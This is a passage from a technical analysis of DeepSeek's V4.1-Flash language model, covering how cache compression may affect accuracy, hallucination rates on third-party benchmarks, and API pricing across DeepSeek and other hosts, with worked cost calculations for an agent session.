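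Training alone can raise a model's scores, as happened with V4-Flash. In July, DeepSeek released a retrained version with the same architecture, and therefore the same cache. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs independent tests of AI models, found that the model's score rose by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, to 79%, and from 63% to 66% on AA-LCR, the company's own test of reasoning over long texts. DeepSeek reports a score of 82.7 for V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is close to the retrained version's 79%, so DeepSeek probably compared V4.1-Flash with that version.

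### Small losses without numbers

DeepSeek does comment on the accuracy of several individual changes, but only in words:

| Change | DeepSeek's description | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Encoder-Decoder | "comparable to the baseline" | pre-training |
| Sharing caches across layers | no separate estimate | pre-training |
| Single-Pass *m*HC | "negligible" loss | pre-training |
| Main KV in four bits | "marginal" loss | post-training |
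| Shortlist for later indexers | no separate estimate | post-training |
| Decoder replay | "negligible" impact | serving, simulated in post-training |
| Encoder replay | "barely compromises" quality | serving |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives no score for any of these in its main text or appendices. The appendices list the authors, describe the agent tests in more detail and derive the formula that discourages long answers. DeepSeek refers to its own experiments for most of the claims, so the numbers presumably exist.

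Without them, we can't tell what "marginal" means. In its comparison of base models, DeepSeek treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as equal. If it used the same standard here, the five changes whose effects it estimated in words could each lower accuracy by up to 0.3 points, or 1.5 points in total. That is more than half of V4.1-Flash's average gain over V4-Flash. The losses might also compound. For example, an approximate window does more harm if the indexer also fails to select the passage that would have made up for it.

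The most important omission is that DeepSeek doesn't estimate how sharing caches affects accuracy, although its objection to YOIO implies that it expects some kinds of sharing to reduce accuracy.

LMSYS's replay test, described earlier, is the right kind of comparison because it ran the same weights with and without replay. But with only 480 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so the test might well miss a two-point drop in accuracy caused by replay.

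### An experiment that would settle it

What is missing is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time and keeps everything else the same. Four versions of one model would be enough to separate the main savings:

| Version | Caches | Main KV | Sliding windows after a cache hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one per layer | 8 bits | exact |
| B | shared by groups of layers | 8 bits | exact |
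| C | shared by groups of layers | 4 bits | exact |
| D | shared by groups of layers | 4 bits | bounded replay |

The difference between A and B is the accuracy lost to sharing, between B and C to four-bit storage, and between C and D to replay. All four models must have the same number of parameters and the same training data in the same order, including the very long text.

This would take only two pre-training runs, because B, C and D can all start from one base model. Four-bit storage begins in post-training, and replay depends mostly on how the operator runs the model. A second full-sized run on 45 trillion tokens would still be very expensive, so a realistic study would train smaller models of several sizes and check whether the accuracy losses shrink as the models grow, as the gap in exact recall did in Leng and colleagues' experiments.

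Running the released weights with a more precisely stored cache would take little effort and is worth doing, but it wouldn't measure how much accuracy the model lost to four-bit storage. The model has already adapted to rounded entries, so more precise ones won't necessarily give it the accuracy of a model that never had to adapt.

A test of recall should ask each question in contexts of several lengths, such as 4,000, 32,000, 256,000 and a million tokens. Some questions should require one exact detail, others several scattered details, and others a choice between nearly identical passages. Each conversation should run once without a break and once with a pause long enough for the sliding windows to expire. If compression harms recall, the versions should score about the same at 4,000 tokens and differ more as the context grows.

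The test also has to be large. An experiment needs about 15,000 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89%. Giving every version the same questions lowers that number, because the comparison then depends on the questions they answer differently, but a benchmark with 503 questions is still far too small.

### What would a failure look like to a user?

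DeepSeek names two weaknesses, selection errors in CSA2 and approximate windows after a cache hit. The two would look different from each other to a user. DeepSeek observed no systematic loss of ability from either in its own tests.

After a selection error, the model would answer confidently but overlook something in the prompt. Suppose a user uploads a company's contracts and asks whether one supplier can cancel at 30 days' notice. Dozens of contracts contain the general rule, but one sentence in an appendix makes an exception for this supplier. If entries from the similar clauses fill the 512 places, the model may never attend to the exception in the layers where it matters. It would then give the wrong answer and cite a real clause in support.

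The user might then ask, "What does the appendix say about this supplier?" and get the right answer, because the new wording produces different queries and a different selection from the cache, where the sentence had been all along. This suggests that the model had failed to find the text rather than misunderstood it.

Questions that depend on many passages are also risky. If someone asks how often an error occurs in a log of 200,000 tokens, the relevant lines may contain far more than 512 tokens. The model makes new selections for every token it writes, so it could work through the log step by step, but a direct answer is likely to be wrong. Models with full attention also miscount, so a wrong count doesn't prove that selection caused it.

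An error from replay would depend on timing instead. Suppose a user pastes a long table of test results, gets a one-line reply, and asks an hour later which of the last five rows failed. The replayed tokens include those rows but not the column headings several hundred tokens earlier, so the model might confuse the expected values with the measured ones. It would have answered correctly if the user had asked a minute after the first reply. Such errors are probably rare, because the stored global KV for those rows is intact from the original run.

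A user can check whether encoder replay caused an error by changing the first word of the conversation and sending it again, which prevents the service from using the saved cache. If the error disappears in most of several attempts, encoder replay is a plausible cause. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be selection or the model's reasoning. A single attempt proves little, because the model's answers vary randomly. This check can't detect errors from decoder replay, which happens whether or not the first word is changed.

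### Tests from outside DeepSeek

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the October version 45 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and a new edition of the long-text test AA-LCR. The model ranks second among large open-weight models. Its score supports DeepSeek's general claim that the model is strong, but doesn't show how it did on long texts.

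Comparing such totals over time can be misleading. V4-Flash had 50 points in July. In September, V4.1-Flash had only 40, according to a post by Artificial Analysis that 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reproduces. The index almost certainly became harder in between, so the lower score doesn't mean that the new model is worse. The same post puts V4.1-Flash ahead of the August version of V4-Pro, even though an older V4-Pro already had 44 points in July.

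### Is hallucination the price of low running costs?

Ferreira's headline says that the model's low running costs "come at a price" and that it "still battles hallucinations in agentic workloads". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. If compressing the cache caused hallucinations, that would be an important drawback.

The best-known measurements come from AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes it as 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model generated from authoritative academic and industry sources. A model can give a correct answer, give a wrong one or decline to answer. The hallucination rate counts only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

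$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}, \qquad \text{index} = \text{correct} - \text{wrong}$$

In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 94% for V4-Pro and 96% for V4-Flash. This doesn't mean that 96% of V4-Flash's answers were false. It means that when the model couldn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining. The published rates, together with the accuracy and index scores, allow an estimate of how the answers divide:

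| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, April | 43% | 53% | 3% | 94% | −10 |
| V4-Flash, April | 37% | 60% | 3% | 96% | −23 |
| V4-Flash, July | 37% | 53% | 10% | 84% | −16 |

The last two rows are strong evidence that the cache isn't the main cause. The July version had the same cache as the April one, but its rate fell by about 12 points while its accuracy stayed the same. Retraining had made the model decline to answer more often when it would otherwise have been wrong.

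The design of the test also suggests that the smaller cache didn't cause the high rate. A typical question fits in the 128-token sliding window, and the answer isn't in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights. If the weights don't contain the fact, even a perfect cache can't supply it. V4-Flash and V4-Pro also had high rates, despite their larger caches.

Artificial Analysis reported higher rates for the V4 models than for V3.2, which had a far larger cache. This fits the suggestion, but V4 differed from V3.2 in many other ways, and the July result shows that the rate can change a lot while the cache stays the same.

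Low cost in general doesn't explain the rate either. MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests it has about a billion parameters, has the lowest rate, 1%, in an undated ranking by Artificial Analysis. A model this small is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it must be declining nearly all the rest. By contrast, OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Terra had a rate of 85% in July, about the same as V4-Flash.

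How developers train and grade their models does seem to matter. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most benchmarks reward correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. A model trained that way will guess regardless of how much memory it has.

Models with more parameters tend to cost more to run and to know more facts. V4-Pro is much more expensive to run than V4-Flash and answered more of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. The three base models' SimpleQA-Verified scores also rise with size. V4.1-Flash is almost twice as large as V4-Flash and scored 12 points higher, so DeepSeek improved factual recall on this measure while making the cache smaller.

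V4.1-Flash's hallucination rate would show how often the model answers when it should decline, but not whether the cache causes this. Comparing it with the rates above would also require care, because in August Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the model it uses to grade answers.

Compression could contribute to hallucinations when a model has to recall something from its context. For example, an agent might read a program's documentation and later invent an option that isn't in it. The right answer was in the cache, but the indexer might have failed to select the relevant lines, leaving the model to rely on its weights. A model that tends to decline when unsure might then open the documentation again, while one that tends to guess would make up a plausible option. Cache compression and guessing could therefore make each other's effects worse, though AA-Omniscience measures only the guessing.

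A user can separate these cases by asking the same question three times: without the documentation, with only the relevant page, and with the full history of 100,000 tokens or more. A wrong answer without the documentation shows a gap in the model's knowledge. If the answer is right with one page and wrong with the full history, the model has trouble with long contexts. The user would still need the ablation to show that compression causes the trouble.

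The limited evidence on agents is more favourable than the headline result. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026) reports a "tool hallucination" rate of 0.48% for the October version in Agent Arena, which ranks models using real user sessions. That was the seventh-best result among all models, including proprietary ones. DoNews labels the item as machine-generated and doesn't define the rate, which probably counts calls to tools that don't exist or similar inventions. The figure therefore needs confirmation from Arena.

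## What do the savings do to the price of running the model?

V4.1-Flash costs less to use than V4-Flash did in its last weeks, but more than V4-Flash did before mid-August. A long agent session that costs about 10.5 cents on V4.1-Flash off-peak would have cost 18 cents on V4-Flash in early September and 8.4 cents in July. The smaller cache makes the model cheaper to serve, but DeepSeek's prices also depend on demand, and they have changed sharply while the cache stayed the same.

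### What each charge pays for

DeepSeek's API customers pay separate prices for input already in the cache, input the model has to process, and output. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the bill is the number of tokens times the price, so there is no separate fee for storage. Franzen gives the off-peak prices of V4.1-Flash from 10 September, each of which doubles at peak times.

| Charge | Off-peak price per million tokens | Main resources behind it | What lowers the cost in V4.1-Flash |
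|---|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | $0.003 | SSD space, data transfer | shared caches, four-bit storage, no sliding windows on SSD |
| Uncached input | $0.15 | computation in prefill | most prompt tokens skip the decoder |
| Output | $0.60 | decode time, HBM | smaller caches, DSpark |

Cache hits require hardly any arithmetic, so most of the cost of serving them falls when the cache is smaller. The price of uncached input has to cover computing new cache entries and writing them to SSD, whether or not anyone reuses them. By the parameter counts in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model does more arithmetic per token than V4-Flash only when generating output. The savings on output come from fitting more conversations on each decode chip and drafting several tokens at a time.

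The charges don't exactly match the resources a request uses. A long context occupies HBM the whole time the model generates output, but an output token costs the same after a prompt of 500,000 tokens as after one of 1,000. Customers pay for the longer context through the input charges, once per request.

### Prices from April to November

On the day V4 launched, Simon Willison's *DeepSeek V4—almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price* (2026) listed V4-Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 for output, cheaper than any of the small models he compared it with. A day later, DeepSeek cut its fees for cache hits. Gülen's *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount* (2026) gives the new V4-Pro fee as about $0.0036. DeepSeek's product page lists the same fee for V4-Pro and $0.0028 for V4-Flash.

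DeepSeek raised its prices steeply in August. At V4-Pro's general release, it announced new rates from 16 August and introduced the split into peak and off-peak hours (DeepSeek, 2026). APIYI (2026) compared the old and new rates and found that V4-Flash would cost between 3.1 and 5 times as much at peak. Even then, a million output tokens cost $1.32, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026).

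| Date (2026) | Model | Cache hit | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4-Flash | – | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| after the cut in cache-hit fees | V4-Flash | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| 16 August, off-peak | V4-Flash | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| 16 August, peak | V4-Flash | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| 10 September, off-peak | V4.1-Flash | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| 10 September, peak | V4.1-Flash | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |

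DeepSeek promised "lower API prices" in its launch announcement for V4.1-Flash. Prices are lower than the August prices, which had been in force for less than four weeks. They fell by 57% for cache hits, 32% for uncached input and 9% for output. (第一财经's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正* (2026) puts the cut for cache hits at 60%, based on the prices in yuan.) Compared with the prices before August, off-peak prices are 7% higher for cache hits and uncached input, and more than twice as high for output. At peak, output costs over four times as much as it did before August.

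The September price cuts roughly follow the order of the technical savings. The largest was for cache hits, where the model improved most, and the smallest was for output, which takes more arithmetic than before. The 32% cut for uncached input is close to the 38% reduction in active parameters during prefill. But it's hard to draw conclusions from this, because until August DeepSeek charged slightly less than the September price for a cached token that took up eight times as much SSD space.

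The time of use affects the price more than any of these cuts. Under the August price list, peak hours were 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, which is most of the working day in Beijing. The other 133 of the week's 168 hours were half price, including the whole working day in New York.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have changed its token prices since September, as the October release note lists no new ones. On 26 November, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, listed the October version of V4.1-Flash at $0.15 and $0.60, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026).

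overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026) shows OpenRouter's listed input price falling from $0.15 to $0.006 on 9 November and returning to $0.15 four days later. overfeed.news attributes such changes to DeepSeek, but this is very likely a mistake, because the listed price of the old V4-Flash swung just as much in October and November, after DeepSeek had stopped serving that model. The swings more likely reflect which host's offer OpenRouter displayed each day.

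### An agent session of 100 steps

Suppose an agent begins with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 100 requests, and the model replies to each with 500 tokens. Every request after the first contains the whole history plus 2,000 new tokens, such as the output of a test, so the last request is 267,500 tokens long.

The uncached input is easy to count: 20,000 tokens at the start and 99 × 2,000 later on, or 218,000 in all. The model writes 50,000 tokens. For the cached input, count how often the model has to reread each piece of text. It rereads the start in all 99 later requests. The tokens that arrive with the second request come up again 98 times, those from the third 97 times, and so on, for a total of 4,851 rereadings of 2,000 tokens each. The replies add 4,950 rereadings of 500 tokens:

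$$99 \times 20{,}000 + 4{,}851 \times 2{,}000 + 4{,}950 \times 500 = 14{,}157{,}000$$

| | Tokens | Off-peak price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 14,157,000 | $0.003 | $0.042 |
| Uncached input | 218,000 | $0.15 | $0.033 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.60 | $0.030 |
| Total | | | $0.105 |

Cache hits account for 40% of the bill, although a cached token costs only a fiftieth as much as an uncached one. This bears out DeepSeek's statement that these charges often make up a large share of what an agent costs. The same session at other prices comes to:

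| Prices | Total | Share for cache hits |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 16 August | $0.084 | 47% |
| V4-Flash, from 16 August, off-peak | $0.180 | 55% |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.105 | 40% |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.210 | 40% |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak, but $0.028 for cache hits | $0.459 | 86% |

The last row is hypothetical and uses ten times V4-Flash's cache-hit price from before August, which would still be more than 80% below the price of uncached input. At that price, the session would cost over four times as much, and nearly all of the bill would be for text the model had already processed.

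Cache hits make up a larger share of the price in longer tasks, because the number of tokens reread grows with the square of the number of steps. With 200 steps, the model writes twice as much but rereads 53 million tokens. The price rises 2.7-fold to 28 cents, and cache hits account for 57% of it.

### What a missed cache costs

In the example, 98.5% of the input comes from the cache. If *h* is that share, the average off-peak price of a million input tokens is:

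$$0.003\,h + 0.15\,(1 - h) = 0.15 - 0.147\,h \text{ dollars}$$

The total changes quickly as *h* falls:

| Input served from cache | Cost of the session |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | $0.105 |
| 97.2%, as in DeepSeek's Ascend traffic | $0.132 |
| 90% | $0.284 |
| 50% | $1.13 |
| none | $2.19 |

Each lost percentage point adds about two cents, a fifth of the original bill. If one line of code in the agent program writes the current time at the top of every request, no two requests begin with the same text, so the session loses the entire discount and costs 21 times as much.

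So whether a cache is still stored may matter more to customers than the fee for using it. Smaller caches could also save them money by letting a host with limited SSD space keep eight times as many conversations. DeepSeek's own customers have probably gained little from this so far, because DeepSeek already kept most V4 caches for more than 72 hours.

### Reasoning effort and cost per task

The cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses, and V4.1-Flash lets customers influence that number. DeepInfra, a company that hosts the model, describes a reasoning effort setting from 1 to 100 that trades cost for accuracy. At higher settings, the model writes more reasoning before it answers or acts, and customers pay for that text as output.

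Users may pay for output more than once in an agent session. If the program keeps the model's replies in the history, as the example assumes, an average output token is billed again as cached input about 50 times, which adds 15 cents per million output tokens to the original 60 cents. Doubling the output to 1,000 tokens per step would raise the cost of the session from 10.5 to 14.3 cents.

Lower effort may save less than it seems to, because failed attempts also cost money. On the software benchmark DeepSWE, V4.1-Flash solved 74% of tasks at full effort and about eight points fewer at an effort of 25. Suppose sessions like the example succeeded at the same rates, and the lower setting halved the output. A session would cost 8.6 cents instead of 10.5, but a solved task would cost 13.1 cents instead of 14.2. That saving of about one cent per solved task would hardly cover the cost of having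 someone sort out the additional failures.

For the October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, DeepSeek promised shorter outputs and faster task completion, and called the result "a Pareto improvement in performance and cost", meaning that both got better. It published a chart of DeepSWE scores against cost per task, but gave no figure in the note for how much shorter the outputs are. In the example, outputs that were 20% shorter would reduce the bill by only 7%. Finishing in 80 steps instead of 100 would save more, 25%, because the requests at the end are the most expensive.

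The same release note introduced a charge, separate from the token prices, of $0.75 per 1,000 web searches or page fetches. Since the end of October, it has also applied to searches that run inside agent programs such as Claude Code. One search costs as much as rereading 250,000 cached tokens, and twenty searches would add 14% to the cost of the example session.

### What other hosts charge

Dozens of companies sell access to V4.1-Flash. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared their offers on 8 October. The last column shows the cost of the example session, assuming every host finds as much of the input in its cache as DeepSeek does.

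| Host | Cache hit | Uncached input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamLake | $0.003 | $0.144 | $0.576 | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.11 |
| DeepInfra | $0.004 | $0.14 | $0.42 | $0.11 |
| Relace | $0.01 | $0.018 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Baidu | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.21 |
| Decart | $0.018 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.28 |
| Alibaba | $0.03 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.55 |
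| Wafer | $0.044 | $0.045 | $1.20 | $0.69 |
| CheaperInference, standard | none listed | $0.07 | $0.30 | $1.02 |

Nearly all of these hosts discount cache hits, but by different amounts. DeepSeek and Baidu take 98% off the uncached price, Alibaba 90%, Relace 44% and Wafer only 2%. For an agent, this discount matters far more than the prices hosts usually advertise. CheaperInference charges less than half as much as DeepSeek for input and half as much for output, but if it has no cache discount, the session costs almost ten times as much there. It would still be cheaper for short, unrelated questions.

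The true differences may be larger. A host that deletes caches after a few minutes will charge the full input price whenever a user pauses for longer than that, and the price list doesn't show this. Some hosts may also pay more per cached token than DeepSeek because their serving software stores the entries less compactly.

### Why the price is not the cost

DeepSeek has not published what it costs to process a token with V4.1-Flash, and its prices are a poor guide to that cost. In August it raised the off-peak price of a cache hit on V4-Flash to 2.5 times its earlier level, although the model's cache had not changed. It also charges twice as much at peak hours for the same work, which it says is to balance demand.

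When DeepInfra first offered V4.1-Flash, it charged $0.30 for uncached input, $1.20 for output and $0.06 for cached input. By 8 October, the cached price had fallen to $0.004. The example session would have cost 97 cents at first and 11 cents a few weeks later, although the model and its architecture had not changed. Better software may explain some of the fall, but competition probably explains much of it, since the new prices are so close to DeepSeek's.

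One can at least estimate what DeepSeek takes in. At full load, one of its Ascend chips handles about 26,030 new input tokens and 903,570 cached ones per second. At off-peak prices:

$$\frac{26{,}030 \times 0.15 + 903{,}570 \times 0.003}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 3{,}600 \approx 24 \text{ dollars per hour}$$

About 41% of that comes from cache hits. The $24 has to pay for the chip, its electricity, and its share of the storage and network, while the charges for output pay for the decode chips. If DeepSeek's costs were known, the estimate would show whether it earns money on input. The estimate is also an upper limit for off-peak hours, when chips are less likely to be fully loaded.

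DeepSeek's prices are probably not far below the cost of running the model. StreamLake and DeepInfra charge about as much as DeepSeek does off-peak, and several companies would be unlikely to lose heavily on every request for long. We can't infer much about training costs from this, though, because DeepSeek had to pay to create the weights that other hosts get for free.

### V4-Pro stays on sale

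DeepSeek planned to retire its larger model, V4-Pro, along with V4-Flash. In its Chinese launch announcement, it argued that V4.1-Flash had overtaken V4-Pro in performance, cost, speed and total time per task. From noon Beijing time on 14 September, DeepSeek would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charge V4.1-Flash's lower prices until V4.1-Pro was ready. TechNode and others reported the plan on the day of the launch.

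DeepSeek dropped the planned 14 September rerouting after one day. On 11 September, it responded to user demand by announcing that it would keep offering V4-Pro after the 14th with the same billing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). 第一财经's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) adds that DeepSeek would give separate notice of any change.

V4-Pro started in April at $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output. DeepSeek soon cut both prices by 75%, first as a promotion and then permanently, as a footnote quoted in *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent* (2026) shows. In August it raised them to $0.66 and $1.98 off-peak, with cache hits at $0.022. At those rates, the example session costs 55 cents on V4-Pro, more than five times as much as on V4.1-Flash.

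DeepSeek didn't say why users objected. Some may have built products around V4-Pro and not wanted a different model to replace it at four days' notice. V4-Pro also remains better at some things. In the benchmark results that DeepInfra reproduces, it answered 42.7% of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, correctly, compared with 39.1% for V4.1-Flash. For work that depends on such knowledge and involves little rereading, V4-Pro's higher price may be worth paying.
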